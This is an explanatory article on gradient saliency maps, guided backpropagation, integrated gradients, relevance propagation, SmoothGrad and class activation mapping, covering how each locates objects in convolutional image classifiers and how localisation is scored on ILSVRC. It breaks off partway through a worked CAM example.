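# Gradient saliency and class activation maps for localising objects in convolutional networks

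## What are saliency maps and class activation maps, and how is object localisation scored?

Saliency maps and class activation maps show which parts of a photograph support an image classifier's answer. Both start from a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the mid-2010s. The network learns to name the main object in a photograph from examples labelled with the object's name but not its location. A short calculation on the trained network can still produce a heatmap, a grid of numbers laid over the image, whose high values tend to fall on the object. People use heatmaps to find objects without paying annotators to outline them in every training photograph, and to work out why a network gave its answer.

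*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the two kinds of map with one photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Guided backpropagation, which sends the score for a class backwards through the network to the pixels, picks out fine, scattered details on both animals, and its map for "cat" is nearly identical to its map for "dog". Grad-CAM, an extension of class activation mapping (CAM), produces a soft blob that shows no stripes or whiskers, because the underlying grid has only 14 by 14 numbers. But the blob falls on the cat when the class is "tiger cat" and on the dog when the class is "boxer". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) similarly describes pixel-level saliency maps as noisy, and Grad-CAM's maps as coarse but richer in information about the class.

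### Inside a convolutional network

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, small grids of weights (filters) slide across the input. At each position, the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative activations with zero. Pooling shrinks each feature map by reducing each small neighbourhood to a single number, which in max pooling is the largest value.

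The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, and yields 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 after pooling. The convolutional stack ends with 256 feature maps of 6 by 6, so each cell corresponds to a square of the image about 37 pixels wide. The cell's receptive field, the whole patch of the image that can influence its value, is larger.

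Receptive fields grow from layer to layer, and the filters respond to different features as they do. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects such as keyboards in the fifth. Deeper layers give more information about what is in the picture but less precise information about where it is. They still retain some information about position, since the top left cell of a 6-by-6 feature map depends on the top left of the photograph.

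Many networks of the period ended in fully connected layers, which lose that grid because each output depends on every value in the layer below. A network can instead use global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, followed by a single linear layer that turns the averages into class scores. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses this design to compute a CAM, which is the sum of the last feature maps, each multiplied by the final layer's weight for that map and the chosen class.

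Whatever the ending, the last layer gives one number for each class, the class score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{k} \exp(S_k)}.$$

Heatmap methods usually start from a class's score rather than its probability. A probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when describing a related technique that generates an image to suit a class. For example, if a two-class network scores "cat" 2 and "dog" 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.73. If the "dog" score drops to 0, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.88, although the evidence for a cat hasn't changed.

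The gradient is the list of derivatives that measure how fast the output would change if each input changed slightly. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. During training, engineers use it to find how the network's error depends on its weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the error. To make a heatmap, they leave the weights fixed and compute how the class score depends on the pixels. Gradient saliency is the size of that derivative at each pixel.

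### From a heatmap to a box

Weakly supervised localisation means finding an object's position with a model trained only on image labels. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) formulate it as a mismatch between the training data and the task. A training label indicates only that the photograph contains a duck, for example, while the task is to classify every pixel as part of the duck or not.

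Most benchmarks accept a rectangle in place of an outline. To produce one, software usually computes the heatmap for the highest-scoring class and stretches it to the size of the photograph. It then discards every value below a threshold, keeps the largest remaining connected region, and draws the tightest box around that region. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15%. Simonyan and colleagues did not rely on a threshold alone, because a saliency map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object. They used the pixels with the highest and lowest saliency to start a segmentation by colour, and drew the box around the result.

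A threshold that is too high shrinks the box to the animal's head, and one that is too low extends it into the background. Choe and colleagues argue that the best value depends heavily on the data and the network, so using one fixed value can put some methods at a disadvantage. A published score for "CAM" or "gradient saliency" therefore depends on how the heatmap was processed as well as on the heatmap itself.

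### Overlap, and what counts as an error

The standard measure of a box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $A$ and the true box $B$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)}.$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. The usual threshold for a correct localisation is 0.5, which two boxes of equal size reach only when they share at least two thirds of their area. A box inside the true box has an IoU equal to the fraction it fills, so a box around a cat's head fails if the head takes up a quarter of the cat's box. A predicted box can also fail by being too large. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a 10×10 pixel object inside a 20×20 pixel predicted box, which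 has an IoU of 0.25.

Their paper describes ILSVRC, the competition that most of the early comparisons rely on. Its localisation task has 1000 classes, with 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images (ImageNet, 2017). Each image has one label, and annotators drew a box around every instance of the labelled class in the validation and test images. The organisers discarded 3.5% of the images from the localisation task because they were too ambiguous, such as images of bunches of bananas.

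An entrant submits up to five guesses for an image, each consisting of a class and a box. Five are allowed because the single label may leave things out: a photograph labelled "strawberry" can also contain an apple, and an algorithm has no means of telling which of the two the annotators chose. The error for one image is

$$e = \min_{j}\ \max\bigl(d_j,\ \min_{k} f_{jk}\bigr).$$

Here $d_j$ is 0 if guess $j$ names the true class and 1 otherwise, and $f_{jk}$ is 0 if the box of guess $j$ has an IoU above 0.5 with the $k$-th annotated instance and 1 otherwise. The maximum makes a guess fail if either its class or its box is wrong. The outer minimum means that one correct guess is enough for the image to count as correct. The average over all images is the top-5 localisation error, while the top-1 version counts only the guess with the highest class score. Many later papers instead report localisation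 accuracy, which is one minus the error.

Suppose a photograph has the label "tiger cat", and the annotated box is 120 pixels wide and 100 high. The network's highest score goes to "tabby". The heatmap for "tabby" lands on the animal, and the resulting box has the right size but sits 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 110 by 90 pixels, or 9,900, and together cover 14,100, for an IoU of 0.70. This is above the benchmark's threshold of 0.5, but the prediction still counts as a top-1 error because the label is wrong, and the measure doesn't distinguish this from a badly placed box. Under the top-5 rule, each guess has its own heatmap and box, so if "tiger cat" comes third, the image passes if the box from the "tiger cat" heatmap has an IoU above 0.5.

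Top-1 localisation error cannot be lower than top-1 classification error, so a network that misclassifies 30% of images has a localisation error of at least 30%, however good its heatmaps are. Known-class localisation, also called "GT-known" (for ground truth) or "CorLoc", removes this limit by computing the heatmap for the true class and scoring only the box. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) reports both kinds of error for a strong system, though one trained on annotated boxes. Its localisation error was 11.7% with the true classes and 14.4% with the network's own top-5 predictions. The network's top-5 classification error was 4.6%. The 14.4% is less than the sum of the other two errors because some images fail on both counts.

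Choe and colleagues favour the known-class measure, arguing that the task is to localise objects, not to classify images. That seems right for comparing heatmaps, particularly those from CAM and gradient methods, because adding global average pooling to a network can change its classification accuracy as well as its maps. The ordinary error is more useful for judging a working system that has to predict the class itself. Newer papers often report both. *TeD-Loc* (2025), for example, gives known-class, top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

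### The methods from 2013 to 2016

In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution to see what individual feature maps respond to. They ran activations backwards through the network to reconstruct the pattern in the photograph that had caused them. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient saliency, which starts from the class score and needs a single backward pass. They showed that deconvolution is nearly the same computation, apart from how it handles the ReLU. They also turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered them in that year's ILSVRC localisation task.

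Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, published in December 2014, while studying whether networks need max pooling. Deconvolution worked badly on their network without pooling, so they combined its ReLU rule with that of ordinary backpropagation and got sharper pictures.

CAM appeared in December 2015. Global average pooling was already used to guard against overfitting, and Zhou and colleagues observed that it also keeps the location of the evidence recoverable up to the class score. In August 2016, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced excitation backpropagation, which passes probabilities instead of gradients down through the network, and only along connections with non-negative weights. Grad-CAM followed later that year and combined CAM with gradient methods.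 It weights feature maps as CAM does but takes the weights from gradients, so it works on networks without global average pooling and requires no retraining.

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) traces the spread of CAM methods from convolutional networks to transformers and large pretrained vision models. *Mutually Exclusive Multiclass Lesion Segmentation in Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that CAM and its descendants remain the most widely used mechanism in weakly supervised localisation, but have persistent faults, including partial coverage of the object and coarse resolution.

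### Finding an object and explaining a decision

Almost all of these papers present their maps as a way both to find objects and to see what a classifier relies on. A map that locates an object badly can still explain the classifier well. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on about six million stock photographs with some 18,000 tags and computed heatmaps for a picture of a family. The heatmap for "father" fell mostly on the child, so it failed to locate the father. It may still be quite accurate as an explanation, and Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the classifier associates "father" with the presence of a child.

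Choe and colleagues illustrate the conflict with ducks. Photographs of ducks show a lot of water and few feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for the label "duck" than a patch showing a foot. A heatmap that ranked patches correctly by their evidence would place the water above the feet, and no threshold could separate the whole duck from the water. This error would come from the training data, so a more faithful heatmap would still reproduce it.

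A high IoU shows that a box matches one drawn by a person, but the network may have used only part of what lies inside. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) similarly cautions that gradients measure local sensitivity and activation maps measure internal activity, but neither shows that the highlighted region would be sufficient evidence for the network's answer.

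## How does backpropagation turn a class score into an object location?

Using the gradient of a class score to locate an object requires assuming that the pixels with the strongest effect on the score lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues made this assumption when they introduced gradient saliency. Most later methods in the family keep the backward pass but change what it propagates or how it propagates through particular layers.

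### A linear model of one image

The derivation of gradient saliency starts from a classifier much simpler than a convolutional network. A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If $I$ is the image written as one long list of pixel values, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the list of weights for that class and $b_c$ is a constant. The size of a weight then shows how much its pixel matters to the class.

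A convolutional network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others. Close to a particular image $I_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network by a linear function that behaves in nearly the same way:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The weights are now the derivatives of the class score at that image, so they change from one photograph to the next.

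A colour photograph has three values at each pixel, and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude. With $k$ standing for the colour channel, the saliency of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k}\,|w_{ijk}|.$$

If a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.7. Taking the magnitude discards the sign, which is probably a small loss for natural photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note that a ball would have negative derivatives if it were dark on a bright background and positive ones if it were white on a dark background. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, but considered the sign useful for handwritten digits, which are always white in the standard dataset.

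A saliency of 0.7 means that changing the pixel's most influential colour value by 0.01 changes the score by about 0.007, as long as the linear approximation holds. It does not give the pixel's share of the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose total value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes more despite its smaller derivative, accounting for 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000.

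The derivation does not guarantee that sensitive pixels will lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues write only that "one can expect" them to. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) likewise treat it as an assumption of the method that the pixels of the named object contribute more than those of unrelated objects. The assumption is plausible for a network that classifies well, since the object is usually the best evidence for its own label, but whether it holds depends on the network and its training data.

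### From saliency to a box

High saliency might mark only part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues used it to identify the object's colours, then used those colours to find the rest.

The procedure fits a foreground colour model to the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency in the image and a background colour model to the 30% with the lowest. Each model is a Gaussian mixture, which can represent several typical colours at once. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 2,500 pixels define the foreground colours and 15,000 define the background colours. The remaining 33,000 or so are not used to fit either model.

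GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, then assigns every pixel to the foreground or the background, searching for the division with the lowest total penalty. A pixel adds to the penalty if its colour matches its side poorly, and the boundary adds to the penalty wherever it separates neighbouring pixels that look alike. The box goes around the largest connected foreground region, as with a thresholded heatmap. Since the challenge allowed five guesses, Simonyan and colleagues repeated this for each of the five highest-scoring classes.

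Suppose the saliency map of a brown dog on grass is bright only around the face. The face supplies brown to the foreground model and the grass supplies green to the background model, so GraphCut extends the region from the face over the rest of the coat. The same reasoning suggests that the procedure might leave out the body of a dog with a black face and a white body, or include the carpet when a brown dog is lying on a brown one.

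In the 2013 ILSVRC localisation task, the method, which trained without annotated boxes, had a top-5 error of 46.4% on the test set. The winner, which trained with them, had 29.9%. The group's entry from the year before, a fully supervised system built on hand-designed features, did slightly worse than the new method, with 50.0% on the same dataset. The network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images, which suggests that badly placed boxes caused most of the localisation errors. Simonyan and colleagues did not report a score for boxes drawn by thresholding alone, so the 46.4% measures saliency and colour segmentation together.

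### Three ways back through a ReLU

Backpropagation carries a signal from the class score back to the pixels, mainly through convolutional, max-pooling and ReLU layers. At a convolutional layer, it spreads the signal over the layer's inputs using flipped copies of the same filters. At a max-pooling layer, it sends the whole signal to the position that held the largest value. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution does the same at both of these layers and differs only at the ReLU.

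Let $z$ be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $g$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ down if $z$ is positive and otherwise passes zero. This is the true derivative, because a ReLU with a negative input has an output of zero and a small change in the input leaves it there. Deconvolution ignores $z$ and passes $g$ down if $g$ itself is positive. Zeiler and Fergus chose this rule because feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Guided backpropagation requires both $z$ and $g$ to be positive. In symbols, with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not:

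$$\text{gradient: } g\,\mathbf{1}[z>0], \qquad \text{deconvolution: } g\,\mathbf{1}[g>0], \qquad \text{guided: } g\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[g>0].$$

Four units are enough to show the differences:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward value $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal $g$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
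| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was inactive for this image, so it had no effect on the score, yet deconvolution passes its signal of 2 down to the pixels. Unit 3 was active and lowered the class score. In a network scoring "elephant", it might respond to stripes. The gradient keeps this unit's signal of −1, and because gradient saliency takes magnitudes at the end, the stripes of a nearby zebra could appear bright in the map for "elephant". Springenberg and colleagues designed guided backpropagation to stop signals from units that lower the activation under study, so it removes the −1.

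The modified signals are no longer derivatives of the class score. Springenberg and colleagues call both "imputed" versions of the gradient. One can apply the modified rules to every ReLU or only to those in the convolutional layers, and *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried both variants.

Guided backpropagation does produce sharper pictures. Springenberg and colleagues replaced the strides in their pooling-free network with max-pooling after training, so that deconvolution could use the recorded positions of the maxima. Guided backpropagation gave equally good pictures with and without those positions, whereas deconvolution failed completely without them. Because adding pooling after training might have put deconvolution at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave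 cleaner pictures. However, a sharper picture is not necessarily more specific to the class. When Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in one photograph, guided backpropagation seemed to separate the objects least.

### From sensitivity to contribution

The investment example suggests a simple way to estimate contributions, which is to multiply each derivative by the value it refers to. Input-times-gradient gives pixel value $x_i$ the attribution

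$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the investments, this gives attributions of 105,000 and 10,000 dollars. For any linear model without a constant term, the attributions add up to the output. According to Ancona and colleagues, researchers first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input to make the maps sharper. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. They also note that a pixel with value 0 always receives an attribution of 0, so if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

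The gradient can also be zero for an input that contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient saliency and input-times-gradient both give the input no importance, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A class score can level off in the same way when the evidence for the class is already strong, which leaves the map dark on the features that produced the score.

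Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the derivative along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and runs in a straight line to the actual image $x$:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. More generally, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient.

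Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the path. A method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective, but argue that their method is the only one of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. For locating objects, the choice of baseline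 is a more practical concern. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline, so with a black baseline the black ball gets no attribution.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treats the class score as a fixed amount to share out. The whole score starts at the output unit. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed on the forward pass, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ its weight towards unit $k$, the share that $k$ passes to $i$ is

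$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

A unit with relevance 3 whose inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1 passes down 2, 1.5 and −0.5. The shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. With inputs of 4, 3 and −6.9, the denominator is only 0.1 and the shares are 120, 90 and −207. They still add up to 3, but values that large would obscure everything else in a heatmap. The epsilon rule keeps the denominator away from zero by adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as the denominator, but some relevance is lost at each layer. The alpha-beta rule shares out the positive and negative contributions separately, in proportions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1.

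In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives the same map as input times gradient as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Suppose the relevance of unit $k$ equals its activation times its gradient, $R_k = a_k g_k$, which is true at the output, where the gradient is 1. If the denominator is the unit's full input $z_k$, including its constant term, the share passed to $i$ is $a_i \cdot w_{ik}\,g_k \cdot (a_k/z_k)$. For a ReLU, $a_k/z_k$ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, which matches the ReLU's derivative. Adding up the shares from all units $k$ therefore gives $a_i$ times the gradient at $i$, and the same step applies at each lower layer. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed this equivalence, and Ancona and colleagues proved the general version. The two maps are therefore not independent evidence about where an object is, and any noise in the gradient affects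 both.

Ancona and colleagues also proved a limit on all these methods. A user might want the attributions of any group of pixels to add up to the drop in the score when the whole group is set to zero. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and the epsilon rule achieve this for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel cannot be used to show that two features matter only in combination. For example, an eye might count for much less without the other eye.

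### Excitation backpropagation

The probabilities that Zhang and colleagues send down in place of gradients describe a repeated draw. It starts at the unit for the chosen class and picks one "winner" at a time among the units that feed the current one. Units with negative weights cannot win, and the chances of the others are proportional to activation times weight:

$$P(a_j \mid a_i) = \frac{\hat a_j\, w_{ji}}{\sum_{h:\,w_{hi}\ge 0} \hat a_h\, w_{hi}} \quad \text{if } w_{ji} \ge 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

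Here $\hat a_j$ is the activation of the lower unit $a_j$, and $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to $a_i$. If three inputs have activations of 2, 1 and 1 and weights of 0.5, 3 and −2, their chances of winning are 0.25, 0.75 and 0. A unit's overall probability of winning is the sum, over the units above it, of each upper unit's probability of winning times the chance that the lower unit wins given that the upper one has. A layer-by-layer backward pass computes these sums exactly, so no random sampling is necessary.

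The rule assumes that activations are never negative and that a higher activation indicates a more confident detection of the unit's feature. ReLU activations meet the first assumption, but input pixels can be negative because engineers usually subtract the average image before training. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the backward pass at an inner layer and sum the probabilities across all feature maps at each position. This makes their heatmap coarser than a pixel map. How much of its performance comes from the choice of layer is a separate question.

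Excitation backpropagation closely resembles relevance propagation: the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ distributes relevance in the same proportions, if constant terms are ignored. It differs more from the gradient, because it gives more to units that responded strongly, while a unit's gradient depends on its activation only through whether the unit is on or off. Excitation backpropagation also drops negative weights, which removes the evidence against a class and can make maps for different classes look alike. Zhang and colleagues found that the plain map for "elephant" failed to suppress the zebra in a photograph of both animals.

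Their remedy is a contrastive map. They construct a dual of the class unit with every weight reversed in sign, which in effect scores "not an elephant". They then subtract its map from the map for "elephant" and set negative values to zero. In the example above, the reversed weights are −0.5, −3 and 2, so the dual unit gives probability 1 to the third input and 0 to the others. The difference is 0.25, 0.75 and −1. Nothing cancels at this layer, because an input that supports the class cannot also support its opposite. But if all three units depend to the same degree on some lower unit, such as a detector of grey skin texture or of grass, that unit receives equal amounts from both sides and ends up at zero. The remaining evidence favours "elephant" over everything else. Since the probabilities are linear in the signal at the top, the subtraction can be done just below the output, and a single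 pass carries the difference down the rest of the network. In the photograph of the two animals, the contrastive map highlighted the elephant.

### Why raw gradient maps are scattered

Gradient saliency maps are often noisy, with bright pixels on the object and many others elsewhere. Thresholding such a map to locate the object leaves small, disconnected regions, and the largest may cover only a fraction of the object. The brightest pixel may lie in the background. The colour models of Simonyan and colleagues should be less affected by this noise, because a few stray pixels among 2,500 hardly change the typical colours.

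In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) collected three explanations for the noise from earlier papers. The scattered pixels might be important to the network's decision. The derivative might fluctuate because ReLUs and max-pooling make the score piecewise linear, with abrupt changes in slope where the pieces meet. Or the score might have levelled off, as in the one-ReLU example, though that better explains dark patches on the object than bright specks away from it. Kim and colleagues criticised researchers for building new methods on these hypotheses without rigorously testing them.

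Smilkov and colleagues had some evidence for the jumps. They added a small amount of random noise to a photograph in gradual steps, so little that a person could not tell the last image from the first, and followed the derivative for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivative fluctuated strongly compared with the largest value in the whole gradient. If a derivative changes this much between images that look identical, its value at any one of them means little. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

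$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_m), \qquad \eta_m \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. This advice comes from judging the maps by eye, since there was no measure of a correct map.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a theoretical explanation for the fluctuations in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number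 of layers $L$, which after 24 layers is less than one in ten million. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of activations, it falls only roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ in these networks, and is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

This supports the reasoning behind SmoothGrad but doesn't establish why a saliency map is speckled. The proofs concern untrained, fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They also found similar behaviour in convolutional networks on real data. But their correlations compare the gradients at two different inputs, whereas speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in the gradient at one input.

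Averaging has its own problems. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the score as a mixture of slow and fast variations in each pixel's value. Taking a derivative multiplies each variation by its frequency, so a ripple ten times as fast as another of the same height counts ten times as much. Adding noise and averaging suppresses the fastest ripples. For the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, the two effects together weight a variation of frequency $\omega$ by

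$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

This weight peaks at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the most heavily weighted frequency. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that maps of the same image at two noise levels can contradict each other. If someone adjusts the noise until the map settles on the object, their choice of noise level may therefore determine the answer. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, where the network's behaviour is irrelevant to real photographs. It attributes up to 12.6% of the noise-related probability in its test to such samples.

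The best evidence on the speckle itself comes from *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023), which measured how much of a gradient map consists of fine spatial detail, the kind that alternates from one pixel to the next. In a ResNet50, a common residual network, this share jumped at each max-pooling layer on the way back to the pixels. It also did so in an untrained network, so training is not the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the share diverge clearly from the original network's. Results were similar in a second architecture, VGG16.

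In the backward pass, if a signal of 4 arrives at a max-pooling layer with 2-by-2 neighbourhoods, one position receives 4 and the other three receive 0. Average pooling would give each position 1. Across the whole feature map, max pooling therefore produces isolated spikes. Muzellec and colleagues also blame strided convolutions, in which the filter moves more than one pixel at a time. When a 3-by-3 filter moves in steps of two, some input positions fall under one placement of the filter and others under two or four, so even a perfectly smooth signal from the layer above becomes uneven as it passes backward.

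If the fine detail in the gradient is an artefact, removing it should do no harm. Muzellec and colleagues filtered it out and checked how well the linear approximation still predicted the network's output for slightly altered images. The error stayed close to that of the full gradient, and well below that of a shuffled gradient or one set to zero. Filtering also raised gradient saliency from 0.18 to 0.28 on a measure of faithfulness that tracks the network's output as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance. However, they had chosen the amount of filtering to maximise this measure on a separate set of images, and a second measure of faithfulness barely changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after). The improvement was smaller for vision transformers, which suggests that their gradients have a different problem. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still names pooling as the likely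 reason why gradient methods do poorly on convolutional networks, and includes the filtered versions in its comparison.

Whole background regions can also light up, which pooling does not explain. To study this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on small photographs in which they had replaced the upper left corner, 10 by 10 pixels, with random values. The corner carried no information about the class, and test accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps were not dark there. They call such maps untruthful. The maps are wrong if read as showing which pixels are evidence for the class, but they may be correct as derivatives, since altering the corner would change the score a little.

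Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a network doesn't filter out irrelevant features as it computes its answer. In 100 photographs, switching off activations on the object lowered the correct class's score much more than switching off activations in the background, yet the feature maps seemed to retain both about equally often. Any feature that passes the ReLUs leaves a path for the backward signal. Kim and colleagues then followed that signal through a network trained on ImageNet and found that repeated multiplication turned small background values near the output into large ones at the pixels.

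They proposed to cut these paths at every layer by passing the signal through a ReLU only if activation times gradient exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the rule is the same as guided backpropagation followed by multiplying by the input. For their comparisons they set it at the 98th percentile of each layer, which removed nearly all the background but left only the most influential features. On a butterfly, these were the spots on the wing.

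## How does class activation mapping locate an object, and what has it to do with gradients?

Class activation mapping takes the last feature maps, which the network has already computed, and weights them for the chosen class. It needs no backward pass, so it never goes back through the earlier max-pooling layers and strided convolutions, which are the likely sources of speckle in gradient saliency. In the networks for which Zhou and colleagues designed the method, the resulting map is exactly what input-times-gradient produces at the last convolutional layer.

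### Splitting the class score by position

Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at column $x$ and row $y$ of the last convolutional layer. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to one number, $F_k$, which Zhou and colleagues write as a plain sum over the cells. Dividing by the number of cells to get a true average would rescale everything equally and leave the shape of the map unchanged. The final layer multiplies each $F_k$ by a weight $w_k^c$ for class $c$ and adds up the results:

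$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

Since both operations are sums, their order doesn't matter:

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The grid $M_c$ is the CAM for class $c$. Its cells add up to the class score, so each cell is the part of the score that comes from its position. Zhou and colleagues set the final layer's constant term to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. With a nonzero constant, the cells add up to the score minus that constant.

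Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, describe the same exchange as swapping two layers. A network could apply the final weights in every cell before pooling the feature maps, rather than after, without changing its output. The CAM is the grid of class scores, one per cell, that the network would then compute just before pooling.

A grid of four cells is enough for an example. Suppose a photograph shows a tiger cat with its face at the top left and its striped body down the right side. One feature map responds to cats' faces and another to stripes:

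$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

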